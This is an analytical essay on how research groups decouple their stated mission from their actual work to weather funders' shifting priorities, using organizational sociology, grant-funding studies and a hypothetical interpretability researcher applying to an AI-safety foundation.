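# Decoupling stated mission from practice to protect researchers from funders' changing priorities

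## Why research groups say one thing and do another

Decoupling is a lasting gap between what an organization formally says it does and what its members do. Sociologists adopted the term in the 1970s, largely to explain schools and other public bodies whose official rules had little effect on daily work. The same gap occurs in research when a group tells its funder that it works on cancer, clean energy or national defence, while its members do curiosity-driven research, which is work chosen out of a desire to understand something, with no particular use in view. Some people think the gap protects such work from donors' changing tastes, while others think it misleads the donors and, in time, the researchers themselves.

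### How project grants leave room for a gap

Project grants fund much academic research. Researchers submit proposals, reviewers score them, and the winners receive money for a fixed term, usually a few years. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, define a grant as an upfront payment for research output that nobody can fully specify or write into a contract. A grant does not depend on success, as a prize does, or name what the researcher must deliver, as a research contract does. If the project fails, the funder cannot ask for the money back.

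Such loose terms are useful because funders cannot always specify in advance what research should produce. In the 1970s the US National Science Foundation gave Ronald Rivest, then an assistant professor at MIT, a grant titled "concrete computational complexity". He and two colleagues used the money to develop the RSA algorithm, an encryption method that secure internet commerce came to depend on. The foundation had not anticipated this result and could not have requested it. Azoulay and Li contrast the case with the million-dollar prize that Netflix announced in 2006 for a better film-recommendation algorithm. Netflix could state in advance exactly which number it wanted to improve.

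This freedom makes funders depend heavily on what researchers tell them. In *Designing Scientific Grants*, Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) note that researchers may know more than the funder about how good their proposals are, and that the funder may be unable to enforce exactly how they use the money. Funders therefore judge the proposal beforehand and the publication record afterwards. A group with a strong list of papers can pass the later check even if the papers do not serve the purpose stated in the application.

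Scientists have tailored their pitches to patrons since the beginnings of modern science. Galileo discovered four moons of Jupiter in 1610, named them after the Medici family, and promised the Grand Duke of Tuscany "such inventions as no other prince can match". According to Carnehl and colleagues, he received a court appointment and a university post with no teaching duties.

Funders sometimes change their priorities because the evidence about what is worth funding has changed, as when an epidemic breaks out or a promising line of work runs dry. But an election, a new programme director, a founder's new enthusiasm or a fall in the donor's fortune can also redirect the money. Azoulay and Li note that public grants are politically vulnerable too, because their benefits are hard to predict and hard to trace back to the grant. Funder fashion is a change in priorities that does not track a change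 in the evidence. Researchers in a laboratory can find it difficult to tell fashion from a justified change, and a group whose money is at stake has a strong motive to call the change a fashion.

The harm from a change in a funder's priorities depends on how many funders a group has. A group with ten equal funders loses a tenth of its income if one stops supporting its work, while a group with a single funder can lose everything at the next renewal, including the salaries of people whose skills took years to build. Universities seldom make up the loss, because most have little capacity to support researchers who lack outside grants. The group can look for other money, change its research, or relabel it, which means presenting unchanged work in new terms so that it fits what the funder now wants.

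### Thompson's protected core

The idea that organizations shield their real work from outside disturbance goes back to the sociologist James D. Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967). Thompson saw a paradox, which Lynn (2005) summarizes in *Organizational Buffering*: an organization needs internal stability to be efficient, but it has to adapt to the outside world to be effective. Thompson's solution was to give the two jobs to different parts of the organization. The technical core does the central work, such as running the assembly line in a factory, linking depositors with borrowers in a bank, or treating patients in a hospital. Specialists at the edge, in purchasing, law or marketing, deal with outside changes first, and managers in between turn the remaining disruption into adjustments the core can absorb.

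Thompson stated the tactics as propositions, which Kamps and Pólos (1999) later expressed in formal logic in *Reducing Uncertainty*. Organizations try to seal off the core. They surround it with input and output components, such as warehouses, smooth the flow of supplies and products, and forecast the changes they can neither absorb nor level out. They resort to rationing when these tactics fail.

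A laboratory can do all of these things. It can keep a reserve fund in place of a warehouse, smooth its income by staggering grants so that they do not all end in the same year, forecast by talking to programme officers, and ration by choosing which projects survive a lean year. None of this requires anyone to misdescribe the work. Buffering means shielding the working core from outside disturbance, and decoupling is only one way to do it.

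The evidence for Thompson's account is thin, given how well known it is. Lynn found only five direct tests of whether buffering dampens outside turbulence, and two of them departed considerably from Thompson's theory. The other three gave mixed results. One found that school systems were more heavily buffered than oil producers, the opposite of what Thompson predicted. Another found that buffering increased with uncertainty and organization size, as he predicted. Lynn also reports that critics have long argued that buffers make employees less alert to outside changes. This criticism applies to research too, because researchers shielded from funders' changing priorities may be just as shielded from good reasons to change.

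### Meyer and Rowan's argument

Ten years after Thompson's work, Meyer and Rowan (1977) took up a different puzzle in *Institutionalized Organizations*: if formal structure exists to control work, why does it spread so widely where it controls so little? Their data came from elementary schools in California, according to Tsuboyama (坪山, 2011) in *脱連結の組織過程*, a Japanese review of the decoupling literature. The schools had strict formal rules about curricula, teachers' credentials and the classification of pupils, but hardly anyone coordinated or checked what teachers did in the classroom.

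Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt structures because other people regard them as proper. Every field has rules about what a serious organization looks like. Meyer and Rowan call these rules myths because people assume they are rational without checking how they affect results. A respectable company, for example, has a personnel department and a safety programme, and it commissions econometric analyses that possibly no one reads or believes. These practices give the company legitimacy, which brings in money and improves its odds of survival, regardless of how they affect the quality of its work.

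Meyer and Rowan include an organization's stated goals, its policies and the vocabulary it uses to describe them in its formal structure, so their theory covers a research group's mission statement. They wrote in 1977 that "affixing the right labels to activities can change them into valuable services", which could also describe grant applications.

The approved structures then conflict with the work because they are too general for particular cases. A government curriculum, for example, may not suit a given class of pupils. Hiring a Nobel Prize winner can bring a university research grants and brighter students but reduce the teaching it gets for each dollar. Different outsiders also make incompatible demands. These problems are worst where output is hard to appraise, and Meyer and Rowan's examples include research and development units, schools and government bureaucracies. No one can inspect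 basic research the way customers inspect a car before buying it.

An organization in this position has several unattractive options. It can refuse the required forms and lose support, or cut itself off from the outside and disillusion everyone who has to deal with it. It can promise reform, which implies that its present structure is not valid. Or it can openly admit that the structure does not fit the work, which Meyer and Rowan thought would sabotage its legitimacy. Their prediction matters because critics of decoupling in science want research groups to do something close to this.

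On this account, organizations keep their official structure but let daily work diverge from it. Managers delegate to professionals and don't inspect their work closely. Goals become vague. Hospitals, for example, commit to treating patients, which is easier to demonstrate than curing them. Organizations also keep performance figures out of view. Because nobody has to reconcile the official rules with daily practice, there are fewer disputes, and the organization can draw support from a wider range of outsiders.

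Such an organization stays orderly because its members and backers each assume that the others are doing their jobs properly, which Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence and good faith. Drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman's studies of how people help one another save face, they describe habits of avoidance, discretion and overlooking. Inspection would undermine this confidence by suggesting that people might not be acting competently and in good faith, so the organization keeps inspection rare or turns it into a ceremony. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government offices also accept credentials and broad categories at face value. Meyer and Rowan argue that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent", since people who feel trusted will work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right.

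Meyer and Rowan's account of organizations such as schools and hospitals reverses the direction of protection in Thompson's theory. Thompson's buffers keep the outside world from disturbing the work, whereas in Meyer and Rowan's account decoupling mainly protects the formal structure from the work, whose messy details would discredit the official story. The people doing the work gain freedom as a by-product, whether their work is good or bad. Meyer and Rowan also took no position on whether the arrangement serves society. They allowed that it may produce ineffectiveness and that it may, by binding people to larger purposes, do better in the long run than close control. Their 1977 article therefore explains how a gap between mission and practice can survive, but gives no evidence that the work behind it deserved protection.

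### Arrangement or facade

Researchers have since interpreted decoupling in two quite different ways. In the original interpretation, it is a functional arrangement that lets work continue, and outsiders more or less knowingly go along with it. Tsuboyama stresses that, for Meyer and Rowan, staff need to believe in the structure as much as anyone does, so the organization does not have one story for insiders and another for the public. School boards and parents overlook the gap between structure and practice as long as they gain something by it.

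Much of the later work describes decoupling as a facade that deceives outsiders. Christine Oliver did much to establish this view in 1991, when she catalogued how organizations respond to outside pressure and listed decoupling with concealment as an avoidance tactic. The best-known evidence comes from James Westphal and Edward Zajac, who studied large American companies that announced long-term incentive plans for their chief executives between 1972 and 1990. Companies use such plans to signal that managers will put shareholders' interests first. Of 419 announced plans, 45% were still not in use two years later, yet share prices had risen when the plans were announced.

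The facade reading is now so familiar that scholars find it in the 1977 article itself. The handbook chapter *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) summarizes the original theory as implying that organizations that decouple must avoid close inspection or be exposed as frauds. That summary fits poorly with Meyer and Rowan's denial of fraud. Still, the 1977 article describes organizations that make performance data invisible, and Tsuboyama concedes that much of it is open to the strategic reading.

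The same facts can support rival accounts, as with a gypsum mine that the sociologist Alvin Gouldner described in 1954. The mine's insurance company required a smoking ban, and signs hung everywhere, but people smoked freely except when the company's inspector came. Some later writers think management and workers joined to fool the insurer. Others think nobody planned the gap between rule and practice, and trace it to a fight inside the mine, in which a strict new manager provoked a wildcat strike and then had to let some rules lapse.

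In research funding, which reading applies depends on what the funder knows. A programme officer who understands that "applications to energy storage" is a stock phrase, and funds the proposal because the chemistry is good, is a party to the arrangement, while a donor who takes the phrase literally is not. Tsuboyama thinks each reading can be true of some cases, and adds that some outsiders may make demands knowing that the organization will have to decouple.

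Research groups probably have less room than they once did to say one thing and do another. Scholars used to see a gap between policy and practice as the best way to protect an organization's routines, according to Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, but more audits and monitoring now push organizations to do what they say. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that a different gap then becomes more common, in which an organization carries out its policy but the policy does little to achieve its goal.

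### The case for the gap and the case against it

Defenders of decoupling argue that good research takes longer than funders stay interested, and that researchers usually know better than donors which questions are ready to be studied. If groups changed their work whenever funders' priorities changed, they would drop promising projects halfway, lose trained people and start again on whatever was in favour. Describing the work in the funder's current terms takes little effort, keeps the money coming and lets researchers choose the questions. Defenders say the funder benefits too, because it gets better science than it would if researchers followed its instructions exactly.

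Opponents argue that funders have the right to decide what their money is for. When a donor pays to prevent a particular harm and the group chooses its work on other grounds, the donor loses the chance to fund someone who would have tried to prevent it. The damage grows when many groups in a field describe their work by its supposed benefits. Funders, students and eventually the researchers come to believe that far more effort is going into the problem than really is, so nobody can see where effort is missing. A group that has learned to deflect fashions has also learned to deflect justified criticism, because the two look the same to it.

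Decoupling is easily confused with mission drift and fraud. In mission drift, a group changes its research to suit the available funding. A group that studied soil bacteria might move into biofuels because that is where the grants are, and still describe itself accurately. A group that decouples changes its description but continues its bacteria research. Fraud is, roughly, deliberate deception about something that matters to the funder's decision, in order to get or keep the money, such as inventing results or billing for experiments that nobody ran. Decoupling need not involve any false statement, since a proposal can describe the planned experiments exactly and only exaggerate how much they will help with the funder's problem. But decoupling can become fraud, and how close it comes depends on whether the description departs from the researchers' motives, their confidence or the content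 of the work.

### AI safety research and its funders

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm through accident, misuse or the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. Part of the field grew out of concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI companies do much of the work in-house and some governments fund more of it, but independent groups and many academics have long depended on a few philanthropic funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November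 2022, its philanthropic Future Fund collapsed too, and a number of safety researchers lost grants they had been counting on. Because the main donors care about existential risk, a researcher who is simply fascinated by how neural networks work inside has a financial reason to justify the project by describing the catastrophes it might help prevent.

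## How to tell what kind of gap there is

Anyone who suspects a gap between a research group's stated mission and its practice should first say whether the gap lies in the researchers' motives, their confidence or the content of their work. An outsider needs different evidence for each, and only some involve a false statement.

Suppose a researcher named Marta studies neural networks, computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. One of her networks has learned to add, and she wants to know how it represents numbers internally. It might represent 47 as a point along a scale, or represent the four tens and the seven ones separately. She plans to give the network thousands of sums, record its internal activity, alter that activity and see how the answers change. She is applying to a foundation that wants to stop AI systems from deceiving people,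 and could describe her study to it in three ways.

### Gaps in motive, confidence and content

In the mildest version, Marta describes the experiments accurately and adds that methods for reading numbers inside a network might one day help auditors check whether the figures a system reports match the figures it computed. She thinks this is about as likely as she makes it sound. But she would do the study even if it had no such use, because she has wondered about the question for years. This is a gap in motive, meaning that the researcher's reason for the work differs from the stated one, though the work may still serve the stated aim.

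Nothing in this version is false. That would change if Marta wrote that worry about deceptive AI had led her to the question, but she may never have to explain what did. *The Way We Ask for Money* (Serrano Velarde, 2018) lists what applicants must describe to the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's most influential research funder. They must cover the existing literature, their preliminary work, their objectives, their work programme and the resources they need, but the list does not include personal reasons.

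The gap in motive still matters to the foundation, because it affects what Marta will do later. Suppose the network turns out to handle negative numbers in a strange way that no auditor would care about. Marta will want to spend the next six months on negative numbers, while a researcher who worried mainly about deception would move on.

In another version the experiments are the same, but Marta writes that the project "will give auditors a reliable way to detect deception", though she privately puts the chance of that at one in fifty. This is a gap in confidence, because she asserts the link between the work and the stated aim more strongly than she believes it. The sentence is insincere even if the project succeeds. If she had written "could", the sentence would be literally true, but a reader who takes it as a reason to fund the study would probably still infer better odds than one in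 fifty. Reviewers who read many exaggerated impact statements may discount hers, but she has still written something she doesn't believe. A researcher who has talked herself into the claim is wrong about the odds, but she has no gap in confidence because she believes what she wrote.

In the last version, Marta writes that she will build and test a tool that flags deceptive answers, and then spends the grant on addition. This is a gap in content, because the work she did differs from the work she described. It matters a good deal when her plan changed. If she already intended to work on addition when she applied, she made a false statement about the work the foundation thought it was funding. If she meant to build the tool and turned to addition after it failed, the proposal was true when she wrote it, and the fair complaint is that she should have told the foundation about the change.

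One proposal can contain several gaps. In particular, someone who does the work out of curiosity has an obvious incentive to overstate its use.

### Curiosity and use in the same project

Curiosity alone does not prove a gap, because the same research can seek both understanding and use. Critics sometimes argue that because Marta is plainly fascinated by arithmetic, the talk of auditors must be a pretext. That inference assumes that research is either basic or applied, an idea best known from *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report by Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research. Stokes rejected the idea in *Pasteur's Quadrant*, a 1997 book on science policy. He replaced the single line from basic to applied with two independent questions: whether a quest for fundamental understanding inspires the research, and whether considerations of use do. In his scheme, understanding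 alone inspired the physicist Niels Bohr, use alone inspired Thomas Edison, and both inspired the studies in which Louis Pasteur laid the foundations of microbiology.

On this view, Marta can be both fascinated by her question and sincere about auditors. If she chose numbers over colours partly because auditors care about figures, practical use helped shape the project and she has no gap in motive, however much she enjoys the work. If she first thought of auditors when she read the foundation's call for proposals, she does have a gap. Stokes's questions are about what inspired the work, so a useful result years later does not change the answer.

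The two inspirations can also alternate within a single project. *Pasteur's Quadrant*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that borrows Stokes's title, gives the example of the transistor, whose inventors moved rapidly back and forth between basic and applied research. It adds that the distinction is most pronounced when research is still a proposal seeking funding. An applicant may then have to stress one inspiration even though the project has both.

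Funders should not insist on both, because such a rule would give researchers who, like Bohr, seek only understanding a reason to claim practical aims they don't have. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* points out that Stokes did not recommend that governments favour research that aims or claims to fit Pasteur's quadrant, nor did he think everyone should aspire to work there.

### What scientists change when the money changes

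Researchers who depend on grants change their research as well as the wording of their proposals. For *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities about how they chose external funders and adapted their research to them. Their strategies differed between the two countries, which had different funding conditions, and between top scientists and the rest. She found that adapting to funders affected the quality of the research and how innovative it was.

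Laudel later sorted researchers' responses into four classes in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (2023). Researchers can try to change the resource environment, find ways to acquire resources, find ways to use the resources they have, or adapt the content of their research. Relabelling fits best under acquiring resources. But Laudel has no class for changes of wording alone, and she holds that all four kinds of response affect how researchers work and what they study.

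Marta could change her environment by persuading the foundation to open a programme on how neural networks work. She could then describe her study as she sees it. Leisyte (2008), in *Professional Autonomy in English and Dutch universities*, calls this kind of response manipulation, though the term sounds worse than what it describes. She contrasts it with compliance, in which a research group changes its core activities to suit outsiders, and with symbolic compliance, which is another name for decoupling. If Marta complied, she would stop studying addition and study deception instead, and her proposal would be accurate.

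Scientists describe both kinds of compliance, reframing their research and changing it, sometimes in the same interview. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* (Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen, 2022) draws on interviews with ten biomedical scientists at the University of Copenhagen, half in an ordinary department that was short of money and half in two centres well funded by a private foundation. People in both groups reported having to frame or "twist" their research for funders more than they used to. Some had also changed the research itself. A department scientist was switching topics more often in search of "hits", and a centre scientist who had started out "very curiosity-driven" was moving towards drugs that would sell.

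Another centre scientist said that a group with preliminary data for ten projects will submit the ones most likely to suit the current call, even if it would rather pursue another that is more interesting but very basic. Every application can then be honest, and someone comparing the proposals with the group's work would find no gap, even though the funder has changed what the group studies.

Funders can have this effect without giving any instructions. A professor of biotechnology in England told Leisyte that nobody tells him which protein to work on, but that he cannot study a protein if no charity or research council will pay for the work. The biotechnologists she interviewed still said they had a lot of freedom, provided they had the money.

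Researchers also gain some freedom by spending a grant on work it was not meant for. *Governing Science* (Gläser and Laudel, 2016), a review of research on how policy shapes science, reports that selection committees favour proposals close to an applicant's past work. Scientists who want to start something new therefore "bootleg" money for it from an existing grant. If Marta paid for her first experiments on addition out of an old grant for image recognition, she would create a gap in content under that grant. She might also close one in her next proposal, because she would have results to describe honestly. Gläser and Laudel conclude that window dressing plays an important role in securing funds, but that funders' priorities also push researchers towards mainstream, low-risk and applied topics. They add that few studies have traced these changes in detail.

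Closing a gap does not always improve the science. David Kent, a biologist who studies blood stem cells, describes a funding interview in *On research priorities, don't let the tail wag the dog* (2015). He was tempted to promise to work on human samples, or at least on leukaemia genes, although his questions could only be answered in model organisms such as mice. Making the promise and then ignoring it would have opened a gap in content. He could instead have kept it by studying less rigorous questions in human tissue and going back for more money. His work would then have matched its description, but he thought it would have been worse.

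### The conventions of grant writing

Someone reading a proposal also has to know which phrases are the applicant's own and which are standard. In 1921 the biochemist Otto Warburg applied to the DFG's predecessor with a single sentence, "I require 10,000 marks," and got the full amount. He stated no aim, method or expected benefit, which left little room to misdescribe his work.

Serrano Velarde studied how researchers moved from that sentence to the modern proposal. The DFG issued its first application guidelines in 1959 and has not changed them substantially since 1977. She compared 80 successful proposals from 1975, 1985, 1995 and 2005, half from organic chemists and half from political scientists. In the early ones, applicants could admit that they did not know where the work would lead. One political scientist wrote in 1985 that an open research strategy was "an absolute necessity".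 By the 1990s applicants promised success and listed expected results, and by 2005 the political scientists routinely supplied detailed work programmes, quality assurance and risk management plans. The chemists treated failure as a normal part of experimenting in 1975, but by 1995 they preferred phrases such as "it is unlikely that".

Serrano Velarde found that applicants learned the rules from one another and from imagining what reviewers, who are fellow scientists, would want. The DFG did not order the change in language. The change coincided with fiercer competition for grants, though she does not claim to have shown that competition caused it. Her evidence comes only from winning proposals to one funder in two disciplines. She compared the proposals with each other, not with the work that followed, so she shows how the language changed but not whether the gap between proposals and practice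 grew.

Her results do affect how to read Marta's proposal. If reviewers no longer accept openly exploratory studies, Marta has to present her exploration as a schedule with deliverables. Some mismatch between the proposal and the work is then almost certain, even if she doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

Grant applicants in New Zealand tended to overdo their efforts to meet a funder's criteria. *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* (O'Kane, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 41 scientists who held grants from the country's Health Research Council, six of whom had also sat on its review committees. The scientists thought that a winning application had to show that the research was feasible, that it fitted the council's priorities, and that the team had the right record. Meeting these criteria improved an application, but competition was severe (one reviewer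 recalled 93 applications and six awards), and applicants looking for an edge went further than was good for the research.

To show that their research was feasible, some applicants had completed much of the study before they asked for the money, and others cut the risky parts. One scientist said their group had deliberately massaged its proposal to fit the funder's criteria and ended up doing the study those criteria called for, which was possibly not the one it would have chosen. Another described doing the research the group believed in and then shaping the presentation to what the funder would want to see. Both groups were responding to the demand for fit, but the first changed its work while the second mainly changed its wording. Applicants also put senior names at the top of proposals to show they had a strong team, even when a junior colleague would do most of the work. This is a gap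 in content too, since a proposal describes who will do the research as well as what it will be.

O'Kane and colleagues spoke only to researchers who had won funding and relied on what those researchers said about themselves. Researchers who had refused to conform and were turned down might have described the criteria quite differently.

### Checks an outsider can run

The most direct check is to compare the proposal with the group's internal plans, its papers and the people it hires. In Marta's third version, the foundation would find a proposal about detecting deception, a planning document full of experiments on addition, and a job advertisement for someone who knows number theory. The most informative parts of a paper are its methods and results, because the group can repeat a fashionable label from the proposal in the introduction. The comparison can also expose a gap in confidence,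 for example if Marta promises auditors a reliable tool in her proposal but writes in the discussion section of her paper that any application is remote.

A mismatch is weak evidence by itself, because research seldom goes to plan. *The Grant-Writing Moment* (2021), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, describes a sliding scale of how far the research has progressed when a scientist applies for a grant. At one end, the scientist has only a glimmer of an idea, and the eventual research looks nothing like the application. At the other end, the scientist has already done the research. The papers then match the proposal perfectly while the money pays for something else, so a perfect match can hide a gap in content. Dated records help with both problems because they show when the work began and when the plan changed.

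The normal amount of departure varies between funders and over time. One of the New Zealand scientists recalled that people could once win a grant, ignore its aims and follow better questions as long as they published, but said that the council now held them to their original ideas. An outsider should find out what a particular funder tolerates before treating a departure as suspicious. Outsiders also rarely see internal plans unless the funder has made access a condition of the grant. The comparison can't be used to determine motive, because Marta's mildest version would pass it.

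You can learn more about a researcher's motive and confidence by asking what result would end the project. If Marta is working for the auditors, some findings should stop her, such as the discovery that every network represents numbers in its own way, so that a method for reading one is useless on the next. A researcher who cares mainly about deception would then try something else, while one who cares about numbers would be delighted and ask why the networks differ. If Marta cannot name any result that would make her stop, she either has not thought about how her work is supposed to help or does not much care whether it does.

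The answer is easy to rehearse, though. Serrano Velarde's applicants had learned to supply contingency plans, which can sound like stopping rules even though their purpose is to keep a project going when something fails. Some honest researchers will also struggle to answer, because an early study may have many possible uses and no single finding would rule them all out. And a group may carry on after a bad result because changing direction is expensive. The question is therefore more useful when the funder asks it at the start, writes down the answer and returns to it when the results are in.

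An outsider can also ask whether the work would change if the label did. Suppose the foundation lost interest in deception and began to fund research on making AI use less energy. If Marta's next proposal contained the same experiments under a new heading, the old heading had probably not guided her choice of experiments. Sometimes the evidence already exists, because groups apply to several funders and their old proposals can be compared. Gläser and Laudel cite a 1996 comparison of how Dutch and Canadian scientists responded to national priority programmes. The Canadians seem to have used the programmes to fund research they were already doing, while the Dutch used them to expand their specialties in line with the priorities. The study attributes this difference partly to the Dutch having more regular funding to fall back on, and not to honesty.

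Unchanged work under a new label can be honest. If one study serves two aims, as Stokes's argument allows, Marta can describe it to two funders with a different emphasis, as long as each description is accurate and she believes each claim as strongly as she states it. Work that changes with the label may be no better, since the group may just be chasing money. When there are no old proposals to compare, an outsider has to ask Marta what she would have done, and her answer may be wrong even if it is sincere. Gläser and Laudel raise this problem for the whole literature, because most interview studies end with changes that scientists report or announce, and it is hard to tell how far funding caused them. They recommend checking interviews against each scientist's publication record.

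## Whether the gap protects good work

In its strongest form, the argument that relabelling protects good research has four premises:

1. Good research takes longer than funders' priorities last.
2. Changing direction partway through is costly.
3. Researchers judge better than funders which questions are promising.
4. A group that openly refused to follow new priorities would lose its funding.

If all of these are true, relabelling is the only way to get the work done. The argument also assumes that relabelling preserves funding, which many American researchers have had to test since 2025.

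### How long good research takes

Some important research takes longer than a normal grant lasts. For *Beyond breakthrough research*, Laudel and Gläser (2014) interviewed 40 researchers in seven European countries about their projects and the funding those projects needed. Thirty-two of the researchers held grants from the European Research Council, which offers large, flexible budgets over long periods and tolerates risk. One project involved watching a biological process for at least three years. In seven others, all in the natural sciences, the effect the researchers were looking for might not exist. Some projects contradicted what most of the field believed, and some combined fields that held separate conferences. Laudel and Gläser conclude that some research is important to a field's progress but difficult to fund with ordinary project grants.

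Most of their interviewees had already found a suitable funder, so the sample provides little evidence about work that even the ERC would not support. The obstacle they describe is that ordinary grants are too short and rigid for such projects, whichever topics are in favour. The ERC addresses this openly by offering longer and more flexible grants. Relabelling cannot lengthen a three-year grant, but it can help a group fund a longer project with several grants in a row. A nine-year project needs three, and if the funder's priorities change twice in that time, the group may need three descriptions of the same work.

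Good researchers may need freedom to change direction as well as to stay on one question. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists. They often changed direction between winning a grant and publishing the results, because an experiment had failed or had turned up something unexpected. Many of those who did so credited the "protected space" their funding gave them. One compared some funders to trains, which can only reach the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore.

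### What it costs to change direction

The best evidence on this cost comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. Scientists can propose their own topics to NIH, but the agency also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for subjects it has chosen. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their existing research.

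Myers measured the distance between a scientist and a call with an algorithm that compared the call's objectives with the scientist's earlier publications. It gave a high similarity score when both dealt repeatedly with the same rare topics. He then modelled how a scientist decides whether to apply, weighing the money on offer and the likely number of competitors against the cost of entering, which rises with distance. If scientists pass over calls that offer more money but are far from their past work, and apply to closer ones that offer less, distance must be costly to them. Myers used the model to estimate that cost in money.

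Getting scientists to change direction was expensive. Myers estimated in an early draft that moving a scientist by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or about $1 million more a year, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018). That is a small move. In the online appendix, Myers imagines a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between going on to a dengue vaccine in the same species and going on to a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. Familiarity also had much more influence than money on who applied. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

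These figures support the claim that switching is costly, but they don't show how much research is lost when someone switches. Some of the cost comes from equipment, and single pieces routinely cost more than $100,000. Some comes from specialized knowledge. But some comes only from preference, since a scientist who would rather work on dengue wants compensation for leaving it even if the new work would go just as well.

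Myers found that the extra costs of targeted research may be more than offset, because more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants. (In the 2018 draft, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research had come out about equal.) This is awkward for defenders of relabelling, because if funders generally damaged science by choosing its topics, one would expect targeted grants to buy less for the money. Defenders can reply that the gain comes from who applies, not from the change of topic, and that nobody forced these scientists to apply. Both points are fair reasons for a group not to switch against its will, but they don't show that the funder was wrong to move its money.

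High switching costs also give the funder a reason to pay someone else. If it takes four times the money to get a dengue specialist to study a related virus, it is cheaper to fund a laboratory that already studies that virus. A group that relabels its existing work competes with that laboratory for the same grant.

### Who judges research better

Researchers usually know more than a programme director about whether a method works or which odd result is worth pursuing. Their advantage is smaller when the funder is responding to something outside the laboratory, such as an epidemic or a neglected disease.

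Individual researchers also tend to leave gaps that only someone looking at the whole field will notice. NIH staff told Myers that they write targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency has no active grants. Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said his institute used such calls to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected" and to support risky research that might do badly in ordinary peer review. Congress also regularly asks NIH for research on particular diseases. Myers cites earlier work by Hegde and Sampat, who found that lobbying by disease advocates drives many of these requests, and that the lobbying tracks both the burden of disease and scientific opportunity. Even a politically motivated change of priorities may therefore follow the evidence to some extent.

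Researchers also disagree among themselves. Laudel and Gläser interviewed several who were pursuing ideas that most of their field thought impossible or irrelevant. A funder that relies on peer review would be following researchers' judgement if it rejected such a project. Some of the bold projects also failed. In a few cases, it was clear after about three years that the hoped-for effect did not exist.

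Coburn's work on spillovers suggests that neither funders nor researchers predict very well where research will lead. She reports that research in one area leads to advances in another more than half the time, citing a 2024 study of four diseases, which she co-wrote, and two related papers. A group that stays with its old disease may therefore still help with the one the funder now cares about. But a group that moves may also help its old field, so spillovers don't show that researchers choose better than funders. Spillovers do make the choice of label matter less, so the cost of switching becomes a larger part of the decision.

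### What refusal would cost

A laboratory that loses a grant can shrink quickly. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose NIH renewals came late. Over the two years around the delay, they cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the lowest point. Most of the cuts fell on payments to employees, though scientists could soften the cuts if they had other grants. Losing the money permanently would presumably do more damage than a delay.

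Whether refusal would end the work depends on who else might pay for it. Gläser and Serrano Velarde (2018) note in *Changing Funding Arrangements and the Production of Scientific Knowledge* that having several funders can protect a researcher from the demands of any one, but that many of the new sources come with their own conditions. Some researchers find a funder who wants the work as it is. Dana Fisher, a professor at American University, told Grist, an environmental news outlet, that she turned to the Norwegian Research Council when George W. Bush was president. The council funded her study of how climate action in American cities and states could influence federal policy.

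The premise is therefore strongest for a group with one funder and no reserves. Even such a group has options besides refusing or relabelling. It can ask for a final year of funding to finish an experiment, or explain why the old topic still serves the new aim and let the funder decide.

### A worked example

An invented calculation shows how the premises work together. Suppose again that Marta's foundation turns from deception to AI's energy use. Her present work on addition is worth 1. The energy work is worth 2 if the foundation is right about its importance and 0.5 if the change is only fashion. Switching would cost her a quarter of her output, because she would have to learn new methods. If *p* is the probability that the foundation is right, the expected value of switching is

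0.75 × (2*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)) = 0.375 + 1.125*p*

This equals 1 when *p* is about 0.56. Staying is better unless the foundation is right more than about 56% of the time. The answer is sensitive to each of the inputs:

| What changes | Switching wins if the funder's chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the figures above) | 56% |
| Switching costs no output | 33% |
| Switching costs a tenth of output | 41% |
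| Switching costs half of output | Never |
| The new topic is worth 3 if the funder is right | 33% |
| The new topic is worth 1.5 if the funder is right | 83% |
| The new topic is worth nothing if it is a fashion | 67% |
| The present work is worth only 0.5 | 11% |

How much Marta loses by switching depends partly on how far ahead she looks. A year spent learning new methods is a quarter of a four-year grant but only a tenth of a ten-year programme. That difference alone means the foundation has to be right only 41% of the time, rather than 56%, for switching to be worthwhile. Spillovers raise the four-year threshold to about 78% if they bring the two possible values of the new topic halfway towards the value of the old one, to 1.5 and 0.75.

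So far the calculation assumes that Marta keeps her grant if she relabels. If there is a one in five chance that the foundation notices and ends the grant, and she then produces nothing, staying is worth only 0.8 and the threshold falls to about 38%.

Unlike Marta, the foundation can give the grant to someone who already works on energy. If that person is as good as Marta and would otherwise go without money, nobody loses a quarter of their output, and the foundation does better by moving the grant whenever its chance of being right is above 33%. When that chance is between 33% and 56%, Marta is right not to switch, but the money would do more good with the other researcher. The protective argument leaves out this range because it covers only what the group should do.

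### Rewording by US federal grantees

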